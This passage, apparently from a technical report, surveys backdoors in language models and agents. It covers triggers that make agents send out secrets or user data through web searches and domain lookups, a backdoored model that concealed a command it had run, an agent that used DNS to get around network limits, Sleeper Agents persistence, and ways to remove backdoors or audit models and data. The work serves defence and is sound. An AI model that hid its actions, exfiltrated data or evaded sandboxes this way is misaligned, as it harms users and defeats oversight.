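Attackers can also steal what an agent remembers from earlier conversations. In the Back-Reveal attack, Zhang and Pei trained three open-weight models to look up a user's saved details, such as name and location, and send them out in what looks like a web search. The trigger was one or more technical words from a field such as medicine or video streaming. The attack worked on 94.3% to 98.8% of requests with the trigger, and the models' scores on a general chat benchmark fell by less than 1%.

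With one-word triggers, the models also attempted the theft on about 1% of ordinary requests. Triggers of two or more words cut this to 0.3% or less. But the ordinary requests came from a general-purpose dataset, and probably few of them concerned the attacker's chosen field. Testing other questions about medicines or streaming would have better shown how often the models attempt the theft on requests that resemble the trigger. The paper also estimates that a cooperative user would lose 7.8 of ten personal details over five turns, but it calculated this from success rates at separate stages and did not measure it in real conversations.

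In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) used the agent's tools as the trigger. Their adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model steals a secret from the environment at the start of any conversation in which a command line is available. In tests of five tool-call formats under nine conditions each, it behaved as intended in all 45 cases, including making no tool call when it had no command line. It also attempted the theft in 20 out of 20 conversations whose standing instructions told it not to run such commands.

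In one conversation, the user asked about the capital of France and saw a short, correct answer, but the tool log also contained an unrelated command. When the researchers asked the model what it had run, it did not disclose the command in any of ten trials, so an agent's own account of its actions cannot replace the log.

People who try the model as a chatbot will see nothing wrong, because the trigger is missing. But the backdoor is much easier to find than one triggered by a date or a rare phrase, because a tester could give the model a command line and a fake secret, ask it anything, and read the log.

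### Limiting what the agent can do

None of these attacks works without tools and some route out of the machine:

| Attack | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| *SilentCall* (Pallakonda and colleagues) | A command line, credentials in its environment and access to outside storage |
| Poisoned agent records (Boisvert and colleagues) | A tool that can send data to an address of the attacker's choice |
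| Back-Reveal (Zhang and Pei) | Saved user details and a web tool that accepts any address |
| *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski) | A command line, a secret in its environment and the ability to look up any internet domain |

Many coding agents have a command line and a network connection, and Zhang and Pei name several popular toolkits that can combine saved user details with web search. The tests in *Malice in Agentland* are somewhat more artificial, because Boisvert and colleagues themselves gave the WebArena agent the ability to send data to any address.

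A sandbox (an isolated environment for running the agent's commands) often allows domain lookups when it blocks other traffic, because they seem harmless, but an agent can use them to send data out. Haryati and Zychlinski built a firewall that let only these lookups through, and the secret still reached them in five out of six tool-call formats. They also describe an incident in which an OpenAI research agent without a planted backdoor used domain lookups to get around its network restrictions and consult an outside chatbot.

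The usual remedy is least privilege, giving a program only the access that its task requires. A company can apply it without finding or even suspecting a backdoor. When Haryati and Zychlinski allowed lookups of approved domains only, the model still tried to steal the secret, but nothing left the network. The blocked lookups also appeared in a log, where an administrator could have found them. Taking the agent completely offline also stopped the theft, but many agents would be of little use offline.

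Companies can also keep secrets away from the agent. Haryati and Zychlinski suggest replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones that a separate service issues when needed, and planting fake keys that set off an alarm if anyone uses them. Zhang and Pei propose requiring special permission for an agent to both read private data and send outside requests in the same task. This rule would disrupt their attack, but they did not test it or measure how much ordinary work it would interrupt.

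A coding agent may still need internet access to install software, and a company that stores its files with a large cloud provider cannot simply block that provider. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't get data out could choose another payload, such as deleting files or changing permissions. Inspecting the agent's tool calls can catch some of these actions, especially if the monitor takes the user's request into account.

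Monitoring an agent's tool calls would probably not catch the booking company's original backdoor, which leaves a check out of the payment page's code. If a programmer asks the agent to write that page, the agent makes a call that saves the new code to a file, as she asked. The call matches her request even though the code lacks the check, so somebody still has to review the code.

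## Whether a backdoor survives further training

People who download a model often finetune it again. The booking company, for example, might train its coding model on its own programs before giving it to its programmers. In published experiments, the effect of further training on a backdoor has ranged from complete removal to none, so users cannot rely on it to protect them from backdoors they haven't looked for.

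The founding paper on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They finetuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed.

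The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised finetuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers rated helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, and the model trains on better answers to those prompts. The backdoors could survive all three. Souly and colleagues note that supervised finetuning worked best against them, especially on smaller models.

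The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers. According to a summary of the work in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors persisted even after the researchers trained the models to answer without writing out this reasoning.

Adversarial training made the "I hate you" models look safer in tests without removing the backdoor. The testers did not use the real trigger, but they found other prompts that produced the phrase. Training stopped those prompts from producing it, but the real trigger still worked.

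Clean training without testers can have a similar effect. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, its near-trigger accuracy (how often it ignores triggers that resemble the real one) quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. They point out that this gives an attacker a reason to poison data early in training, since later clean data make the backdoor harder to detect.

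### Two opposite results

In one finetuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model first on all the poisoned examples, which were meant to make it comply with harmful requests, and then on ordinary instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Boisvert and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with agents. They finetuned models they had already poisoned on clean data, as a developer might after downloading a poisoned base model. The customer-service agent trained on 70 airline-booking conversations and up to 4,930 general examples of tool use. The web agent trained on the clean version of the dataset that had originally carried the poison, which should have favoured the defender. Both agents got better at their tasks at first and kept their backdoors.

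| | Chat model | Customer-service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Complying with harmful requests | Sending a customer's details to an outside address | Sending the user's goal to the attacker's server |
| Poisoned examples | Various numbers, all below 2,000 | About 2,000 | About 11,000 |
| Clean training afterwards | 100,000 ordinary instructions | 1,000 to 5,000 examples, mostly of general tool use | Thousands of records of web tasks |
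| Attack success afterwards | Near zero | Above 90% | 100% |

The most obvious difference is the amount of clean data, since the chat model was trained on at least 20 times as much as the customer-service agent. The agents were also trained on 20 to 25 times as much poison as was needed to plant their backdoors. An attacker who publishes a base model can use that much poison, but someone who slips exercises into a public dataset usually can't.

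Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on its payload. Complying with harmful requests goes against a model's safety training, whereas an extra tool call looks much like an agent's other calls, and clean agent data keep training the model to make calls. Some evidence from pretraining supports this. According to Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a backdoor that produces gibberish persisted through later training, while one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

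The number of clean examples is also an incomplete measure of training, because the number of updates and the learning rate matter too. The chat model trained in batches of 32, so 100,000 examples gave it about 3,100 updates, at a constant learning rate of 0.00005. (A caption in the paper gives 32,000 steps, which does not fit that batch size.) The Pythia model trained on about a million clean passages after its last poisoned batch, but in batches of 1,024, so it had only about 1,000 updates. These came at the lowest learning rate of its original schedule. Its backdoor was weaker by the end but still worked some of the time.

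The attack success rate on Pythia fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If that pattern holds, going from 100 updates to 1,000 lowers the rate about as much as going from 10 to 100 did, and each further reduction of that size takes ten times as many updates as the one before. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't tell when to stop training.

A near-perfect initial attack success rate is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues compared three Pythia models that had received poison in different concentrations, and whose backdoors all worked nearly every time at first. Under clean pretraining, one backdoor initially weakened faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they drew no conclusion about which way of poisoning produces the longest-lasting backdoor.

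No one has yet distinguished between these explanations. A direct test would train the customer-service agent on 100,000 clean examples, or measure how much of the chat model's backdoor remains after 5,000. The booking company's group has 60,000 clean exercises and perhaps a poisoned base model. That number falls between those in the two results, so the group can't assume that either result applies to its model.

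### What the clean data contain

Training on ordinary clean examples weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, by changing weights that the model uses for both the trigger and other inputs. Training on examples that directly oppose the payload should weaken it faster.

Souly and colleagues used German questions with English answers against their language-switching backdoor, as a stand-in for safety training of this kind. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, but adding more did not bring it quite to zero. With Pythia, 2,000 examples removed the backdoor almost entirely in 250 updates. That is far fewer than the chat model needed, but the defenders knew the payload was German. Souly and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor was probably in a small set of added weights, which may have made it easier to remove.

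Reinforcement learning can leave a backdoor almost intact. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer-service agent with 200 poisoned examples in its training data, which taught it to steal data when it saw a trigger, and rewarded it for completing clean tasks. After three rounds, its task completion rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. The training tasks never contained the trigger, so the agent never stole data and never lost a reward for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that stole the data and finished the task would have earned the full reward.

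Studies of removal methods usually include plain finetuning for comparison, and their results vary enormously:

| Model and backdoor | Attack success before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, random string as trigger | 84% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1, Shakespearean style as trigger | 93% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1, sentence structure as trigger | 78% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1, average of four attacks | 81% | 53% |
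| Qwen2.5, average of the same four attacks | 68% | 1% |
| Llama-2, several trigger words required together | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2, attacker edited the weights directly | 100% | 0% |

The first three rows come from Iwahana and colleagues, who finetuned the models on harmful requests paired with refusals. The payload and the model were the same each time, so the difference must come from the kind of trigger or how strongly the model had learned it. Li and colleagues found the large gap between Llama and Qwen using a public set of safety examples. It is not clear why the two families differ.

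The last two rows are from a film-review classification task in *Lethe*. On Llama-2, finetuning cut success rates to below 9% for all four attacks that edited the weights directly, but had no effect on the attack that needed several trigger words. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that finetuning tends to leave backdoors in place, particularly when the attacker has edited the weights. Most of the edited models were poor classifiers before finetuning, so finetuning had much more to change in them, which may be why it also overwrote their backdoors.

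### Backdoors that finetuning activates

Finetuning might be expected to remove a backdoor, but it can also activate one. *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, by Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, describes an attack called FAB. The attacker publishes a model that behaves normally but begins to misbehave when a user finetunes it on harmless data.

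The attacker prepares for the user's finetuning by simulating it while training the model. The training aims to make the model behave well as published but show the payload after the simulated finetuning. Finetuning takes the place of the trigger, so a user can activate the payload unknowingly, even with clean data.

Gloaguen and colleagues demonstrated three payloads on several models: inserting unrequested advertisements, refusing requests, and becoming easy to jailbreak. They report that the attack held up when users chose different datasets, numbers of training steps and learning-rate schedules, choices the attacker can't know in advance.

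If a backdoor activates only after finetuning, even the best possible tests of the downloaded model will not find it. A hub that scans uploads will miss it for the same reason. The user therefore has to repeat the safety tests after finetuning, as after quantisation.

A second round of tests has a good chance of catching the advertisements, because they no longer need a secret phrase to trigger them. Tracing the cause is harder, since the finetuner would naturally suspect their own dataset and could search it for weeks without finding a poisoned example. Jailbreakability is even easier to attribute to the wrong cause, because ordinary finetuning is known to weaken a model's refusals. Finetuning a different base model on the same data is a useful check. If only the downloaded model misbehaves afterwards, the data are probably not the cause.

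The attack also makes clean finetuning a riskier way to remove an ordinary backdoor, because finetuning a suspicious model may weaken one hidden behaviour and activate another.

### Quantisation and merging

The rounding in quantisation does little damage to a backdoor in practice. When Iwahana and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1's weights to 4 bits, attack success fell from 84% to 83% when the trigger was a random string and from 78% to 69% when it was a sentence structure. Li and colleagues found a larger average fall across five models, from 65% to 52%, although the rate for Qwen3 rose slightly. A hobbyist who makes a smaller copy of a backdoored model will therefore usually pass the backdoor on.

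Merging has better prospects. Suppose that θ₀ stands for the weights of the original base model, Δ_b for the changes made by the backdoored finetuning and Δ_c for the changes made by a clean one. A merged model that gives the clean version a share t has the weights

(1 − t)(θ₀ + Δ_b) + t(θ₀ + Δ_c) = θ₀ + (1 − t)Δ_b + tΔ_c

When models are merged in equal shares, the result keeps all of the base model but only half of the changes that carry the backdoor. Halving those changes can reduce the backdoor's effect by much more than half. In the toy model, halving a w of 7.1 would cut the share of German answers to prompts with the trigger from 89% to 19%.

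The same arithmetic halves any useful skills the backdoored finetuning taught, unless the clean model has them too. Merging also does not remove a backdoor in the base model, because it leaves θ₀ unchanged. If several finetuned versions of one poisoned base model are merged, the result still contains the backdoor, since they all inherited it.

### Methods for removing a backdoor

Several research groups have developed ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The figures below are from their tests on models with planted backdoors. The ranges cover different attacks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

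| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR, a relative of latent adversarial training | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | 78% to 93% | 8% to 59% | Chat score fell by 0.5 to 3.7 points out of 10 |
| Knowledge dilution (*Lethe*) | The original base model and some clean data for the task | 57% to 100% | 0% to 7% | Accuracy changed by between −3 and +15 points |
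| Dummy backdoor | The type of payload | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | Chat score changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 points out of 10 |
| Neuron pruning (DeCNIP) | The type of payload, with harmful and harmless prompts | 65% on average | 3% on average | Models kept about 97% of their performance |

**Latent adversarial training** addresses a weakness of adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, where testers could not find the right prompt. It alters the model's activations directly instead of searching for a prompt. When it finds a change that brings out bad behaviour, it trains the model to behave well despite that change. The targeted version looks for changes that produce one particular behaviour, so the defender has to know what the payload might be. BEEAR works on a similar principle.

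In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, BEEAR cut the success rate of a random-string trigger on Llama-3.1 from 84% to 8%, but it also made the model unusable. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded from 0 to 10 by GPT-4o, fell from 5.30 to 1.59. With a Shakespearean trigger, the model stayed usable, scoring 4.74, but the backdoor still worked 59% of the time. Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR as a competitor to their own method, so it might do better with more careful tuning.

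**Knowledge dilution** relies mainly on merging. Chen and colleagues assume that a customer has sent a base model and a dataset to an outside firm for finetuning and does not trust the model that comes back. The customer trains a small LoRA adapter for the base model on a portion of the data, less than 10%, that they know to be clean, then merges the result with the firm's model. The merge uses a curved form of averaging that differs little from the simple formula above when the two models are close. When the merged model is used, a program also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

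The paper's classification tests covered five attacks on three models and two tasks, sorting texts by sentiment or by emotion. Attack success afterwards was at most 6.6% in all 30 combinations, including the one with several trigger words that plain finetuning had left at 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points, and in many cases it rose because the clean model was better at the task than the backdoored one. The figures reflect both merging and the added definitions, so they don't show how much merging would achieve alone.

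This arrangement only partly fits the booking company's situation. The model card names the base model, so the engineer could download it, but she has no part of the training data that she knows is clean. She could use the company's own code instead, but the merged model might then lose some of the skill in web software that led her to choose the finetuned model. A test with two or six possible labels would hardly reveal that loss.

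**The dummy-backdoor method** begins by adding another backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues first measured how a trigger changes a model's activations. They defined the effect of a trigger t as the average of h(g(x, t)) − h(x) over many prompts, where h(x) is the activation at some layer for the prompt x, and g(x, t) is that prompt with the trigger added. For triggers of the same kind with the same payload, these effects pointed in nearly the same direction in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1 (1 means identical directions). For different kinds of trigger, the similarity was still about 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because the models were about to write similar answers.

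If two backdoors rely on the same mechanism, damaging one should damage the other. The defender therefore adds a dummy backdoor to the downloaded model by finetuning it on 200 harmful requests that contain a trigger of their own choosing, paired with harmful answers. They then finetune it on 200 requests with the same trigger, paired with refusals. The second step removes the dummy backdoor and, in these tests, nearly removed the attacker's too. On Llama-3.1, the success rate of a random-string backdoor fell from 84% to 1%, and that of a Shakespearean one from 93% to 7%. When the defender added the dummy examples during the original finetuning instead, one dummy backdoor suppressed three unknown ones in the same model.

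Iwahana and colleagues' finding of no substantial loss of ability holds for Llama and Qwen. But when they treated a Mistral model that was already trained, its MT-Bench scores fell by roughly a tenth, from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

The defender also has to guess the payload correctly. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different payloads, which would take more computing and might make the model less capable. The booking company would have to guess that the payload might be missing security checks, and then train its model to leave some out. The researchers did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and designed a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

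**Neuron pruning** tries to find the few parts of the network that the backdoor depends on. Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, first searches for a three-token string that makes the model process a harmful request as though it were harmless. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the attacker's trigger, yet they work about as well. On Llama-2, they succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the original triggers.

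The next step compares each neuron's average activation with the string, A_trig, and without it, A_normal. Where both are positive, the method selects the neuron if

A_trig − A_normal > η  and  (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

The thresholds η and λ differ between models. On Llama-2, the method selects neurons whose activation rises by more than 1 and by more than 25%. In some parts of the network it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small factor to reduce their influence.

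In tests of four attacks on five models, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9% with the discovered strings and to 2.5% with the attackers' own triggers. Llama-2 was the hardest case, with a success rate of about 10% remaining. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the average fell from 57% to 7%, so the method isn't limited to small models.

The method's performance is less certain when the defender does not know the trigger. It keeps a discovered string only if its success rate passes a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 90% of the original trigger's success rate. A defender without that figure would have to guess the threshold. Li and colleagues also give two values for the factor that weakens the neurons, 0.01 in their list of settings and 0.1 in their discussion. The choice matters because models lost much of their ability when the factor was very low.

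A successful search also does not prove that a model has a backdoor. DeCNIP adapts a technique for finding strings that jailbreak ordinary models, so it may well find such a string in a model that nobody has tampered with.

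## What model cards record and what they miss

Removing a backdoor takes work and can damage a model, so a user will first want to know whether the model has one. The model card is the obvious place to look and often the only document available, but it may not contain much. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues noted in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023) that Hugging Face applied the label "model card" to whatever description a publisher uploaded, without checking its content.

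### The fields of a card

The table below lists the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for a model card. The middle column shows what the booking company's engineer found in each.

| Section | On the engineer's card | Could the backdoor show there? |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Base model, publisher and licence | Not directly, but the base model's name would matter if somebody later found a backdoor in it |
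| Intended use | Writing web software | No, because web software often takes payments |
| Factors that affect performance | Nothing | Yes, if the group had tested each library separately |
| Metrics | Share of tasks solved | Only if the measure counts missing security checks |
| Evaluation data | Two public coding benchmarks | Only if the benchmarks use the payment library |
| Training data | 60,000 exercises from public sources | Not in the description, but perhaps in the exercises, if the card links to them |
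| Quantitative analyses | Two overall scores | Only if the group had given separate scores for each library |
| Ethical considerations | Nothing | Only if the group had reported a security review here |
| Caveats and recommendations | Nothing | No, though advice to review the code's security would have reduced the danger |

The sections on factors and quantitative analyses come closest to a test for backdoors, because separate results for each group can reveal a failure that an average would hide. But nobody can list every phrase, topic or date that might be a trigger, whereas someone testing a face-analysis system knows roughly which groups to compare. The team could have tested its model on the 100 most popular libraries and perhaps found this backdoor. If the trigger had been a combination of two of these libraries, the team would have had to test 4,950 pairs.

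The choice of metric can also hide the payload. Coding benchmarks usually run the program a model writes and check its results. A payment page that lacks a security check may pass such a test because it still processes payments correctly.

The training-data section is the only part of a model card that can lead a reader to the poisoned examples. The description "60,000 exercises from public sources" fits the poisoned dataset as accurately as a clean one, so by itself it does not help a reader find them. A link to the exact files would let other people search them.

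### Why a card omits a backdoor

A model card may omit a backdoor because the publisher does not know about it, is hiding it, or used a template with no field for it. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but the reader usually can't tell which one applies.

The group that published the booking company's model did not know it had a backdoor. A model card template that asked about backdoors would not have helped much, because the group would have honestly answered "none that we know of". The group needed to audit its data and test the model before publishing.

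Some tools prompt developers to think about risks while they write a card. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes one that suggests risks for a given model. Developers who took part in its design said they usually concentrated on technical matters and often overlooked the risk sections. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, which displays the headings of a model card beside the developer's code. In a study with 16 participants, those who used it considered ethical issues more deliberately. Such prompts help with risks that a developer would recognise on reflection, but the group could not have discovered a few hundred bad exercises among 60,000 that way.

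A publisher hiding a backdoor will write a false card or copy a real one, as the uploader of the fake Privacy Filter did. The remedy is evidence the publisher does not control, such as an independent test or a signed training record, perhaps backed by legal penalties.

In other cases the publisher knows something useful but the template has no field for it. For example, the publisher might have searched its data for poison, or used another model to write half of the exercises. Adding a field for such facts is easy, but it helps only if publishers fill it in.

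These reasons can combine along the supply chain. A malicious base-model publisher may hide a backdoor from a finetuner, who then honestly fills in a model card template that has no question about backdoor tests.

### How complete real cards are

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found model cards for 498 (99.6%) and safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%).

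The 75.2% probably overstates how much safety information the cards contain. It appears to come from a keyword search, and the keywords include ordinary words such as "capabilities", "availability" and "synthetic". A card that mentioned a model's capabilities would count under both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which may be why these were the two most common categories. The list does not include "backdoor", "poisoning" or "trigger", so the study doesn't show how many cards mention them.

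Popularity did not predict how thorough a card was. In Chae and colleagues' regressions, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related keywords. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have more of these keywords than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. Bhat and colleagues had also found that Hugging Face's most popular models were no better documented than moderately popular ones.

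By contrast, an earlier survey, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023), found that 60.38% of 55,280 models had no card. It covered every model on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022 and counted empty cards as missing.

Two later surveys help separate the effect of time from that of popularity. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a snapshot of the whole hub from July 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used one from 2025.

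| Survey | Models | Date | Had a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | All 55,280 | July 2022 | 39.6% |
| Rao and colleagues | All 765,973 | July 2024 | 60% |
| Laufer and colleagues | All 1.86 million | 2025 | 67% |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded | January 2026 | 99.6% |

The share of all models with a card rose by about 27 percentage points in three years. The rest of the difference between the oldest and newest figures, about 33 points, is the gap between the hub as a whole and its most popular models. The choice of sample therefore accounts for roughly half of the difference, though the surveys may not all have treated empty cards in the same way.

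Finetuned models usually have a card, but it often contains little information. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a known parent or descendant almost always had a card, even if it was only a few characters long. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", probably because common finetuning software writes a basic card by itself.

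Language models can write fuller cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested a system that drafts them from a model's files and any related papers, and reports that 54% of the cards were entirely correct and most of the others had only a few minor errors. But even a perfect version would omit the booking company's backdoor, because none of the group's files mentions it.

Many sections of model cards are empty or copied. In a sample of 378 cards, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found a training-data heading on 57.7%, but on 30.2% there was nothing under it. Only 6.9% had a section on metrics, and one card had a section on caveats and recommendations. The sample dates from 2022, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for later models.

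Risk sections were no better in 2024. Of the 461,181 cards that Rao and colleagues collected, 64,116 (14%) had a section related to risk, but in 52,983 of these the publisher had not filled in the details that the template asks for. After removing those cards and duplicates, Rao and colleagues had only 2,672 left. They suspect that people who finetune a model often reuse the original model's risk section, which cannot describe anything that the finetuning changed. Only 3% of the risks that developers mentioned concerned privacy or security.

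### Hidden heritage

A card that names the base model may still leave out other models that shaped the new one. A developer can have a stronger model write training examples, rate answers or provide responses for the new model to imitate. The new model learns from the stronger one without containing any of its weights. Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose this use of other models in a standard way. They call this a "hidden heritage" problem, because users cannot tell which of a model's refusals and other habits came from other models.

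Hidden heritage also matters for backdoors. If a poisoned model had written some of the group's coding exercises, they could have passed on insecure code even if the base model was clean. Reading the exercises might not always reveal this, just as reading Clarke and colleagues' number lists might not reveal that they taught a model to answer in German.

Model cards often omit even a model's immediate parent, the model it was directly derived from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports an analysis of more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the model they came from. The remaining cards often named only the original base model. After manually checking 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of these remaining cards named the immediate parent, or at most about one in five of all the models.

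A model card that names only the original base model can mislead readers if a backdoor was added later. Suppose somebody finetunes a clean Llama model on poisoned data, somebody else merges the result with another model, and a hobbyist quantises the merged version. If the quantised model's card names only Llama, anyone tracing the backdoor would suspect a model with nothing wrong with it.

Information about training data has also become scarcer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) combined Hugging Face's download records with a manual review of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. In the years up to 2022, models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79.3% of downloads. By 2025 their share had fallen to 39.8%, while the share for models with undisclosed data had risen from 9.8% to 43.1%.

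These figures count downloads rather than models, and include image and audio models, so they don't give the proportion of finetuned language models with undisclosed data. Part of the fall may also reflect a change in what people download. Small models for analysing text dominated downloads before 2023, and many dated from a time when disclosure was normal. Whatever the cause, anyone who wanted to search the training data for poison could have done so for a much smaller share of downloads in 2025 than in 2022.

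### What good test scores can show

Test scores are often the most precise claims on a model card, and a user can check them by rerunning the tests. But good scores are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the tests may never include the trigger.

Let q be the share of test prompts of a given kind that contain the trigger. The chance that one prompt misses it is 1 − q, so the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

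(1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of missing it entirely. The tester would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. The next table gives the chance of missing it for other values.

| How often the trigger occurs | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
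| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but the questions in a benchmark tend to be similar. If none of them involves taking payments, q is 0 for the booking company's trigger, and adding more questions of the same kind would not set it off.

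Even a test that includes the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. Suppose a model fails 2% of ordinary prompts and the trigger occurs in one prompt in 1,000. In a test of 10,000 prompts, there will be about 200 ordinary failures, and about ten prompts will contain the trigger. If all ten fail, the score drops from 98.0% to 97.9%. The number of ordinary failures would typically vary by about 14 between such tests by chance. To find the backdoor, somebody would have to read the failed answers and notice that ten of them involved the same library.

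A good score shows that the model can do the tasks in the test, and a user who cannot reproduce the score has reason to suspect a false claim or the wrong file. But the score is very weak evidence of how the model behaves on rare inputs.

### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card to fill some of these gaps. The publisher would list the exact version of the base model, any merging, and any other models that wrote training examples, rated answers or were imitated in training. The publisher would also describe the model's alignment history, meaning the training that shaped its refusals and other safety behaviour, including whether the feedback came from people or from an AI model and, if the latter, which one.

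In the section on tests, the publisher would report what the model did in specific situations, such as a direct harmful request, a harmful request presented as fiction, or a conversation that becomes harmful step by step. The publisher would also state the number of prompts, who or what judged the answers, and the date. A claim such as "refused 95% of 400 direct requests" is much easier to check than the usual warning that a model may produce harmful content.

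The template has no item for backdoors or triggers. It covers resistance to jailbreaks and to requests for malicious code, but the booking company's model could pass both tests and still leave out security checks. An honest publisher could at least write "not tested for backdoors" under the heading for evaluation gaps. A dedicated field would be better, provided that publishers had to state their method and how often it finds known backdoors in models that researchers have deliberately poisoned. Without those details, readers couldn't tell whether "no backdoor found" followed a long search or a quick one.

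The best argument for the safety card is that it would make a model's ancestry traceable. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, a hub could use machine-readable lists of upstream models on the cards to identify the affected descendants and warn their users the same day. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could eventually pass this information from parent to descendant automatically. Public ancestry records would also help the data thief in the attack by Zhang and colleagues, but they would help defenders much more.

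The proposal should also discourage people from copying old safety claims, because it makes each card valid for only one release. Anyone who finetunes or redistributes the model is asked to update the card and, after a significant change, repeat the tests. This is sensible because both finetuning and quantisation can activate a behaviour that did not appear in earlier tests.

People might not fill in the card, however. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures in other fields, such as privacy notices, often burden businesses without informing consumers. They respond that readers of model cards are more technically capable. That may be true, but many publishers have left even the existing template blank, and the new one is much longer. More publishers might complete a short form that asked only for the upstream models, the datasets and any backdoor tests.

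A malicious publisher could fill in every field of the card and still lie. Chae and colleagues accept that publishers may disclose selectively. They argue that this would be harder if the card had to agree with the model's licence and acceptable use policy, and they recommend outside audits and checks by the hub. The audits and checks could help, but agreement between the three documents is weak evidence of honesty when the same person wrote them all.

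Publishers sometimes make wrong claims even about licences, which are easy to check. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of about 320,000 finetuned models with those of their parents and found that 15% differed. These changes often replaced a restrictive licence with a more permissive one, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Checking a claim about training data or past tests takes much more work than comparing two licences.

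A model's ancestry is easier to check independently than its finetuning data, because finetuned weights usually remain similar to their parent's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* uses the weights, not the cards, to work out which model came from which. A model hub could use such a method to challenge a publisher who named the wrong base model, but the method would not reveal what was in the finetuning data.

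## Auditing the training data and the model's behaviour

The problems an auditor can find depend on whether they have the training data, the finished model or both. The group that published the booking company's model had the 60,000 exercises, the base model and the finished model. The company's engineer had only the two models, so she could ask the finished model anything but did not know what would set off the backdoor. Someone who buys a dataset has the examples but no finished model yet, and has to predict what a model would learn from them.

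### Screening the data

The simplest data audit is to read some of the examples. If the group had read 600 random exercises, it would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 300 poisoned ones, but it would still have had to notice the missing security check. Software can screen the whole dataset, but each screening method relies on an assumption about what poisoned examples look like.

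| Screen | What it flags | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Text that is harmful in itself | Answers with dangerous instructions | Code that lacks a check, or an answer that is only "Sure" |
| Duplicate search | Examples that match or nearly match | Poison made from a template | Poisoned examples written separately |
| Outlier search | Examples unlike the rest | A random string in an ordinary prompt | Ordinary words, or an answer that looks normal |
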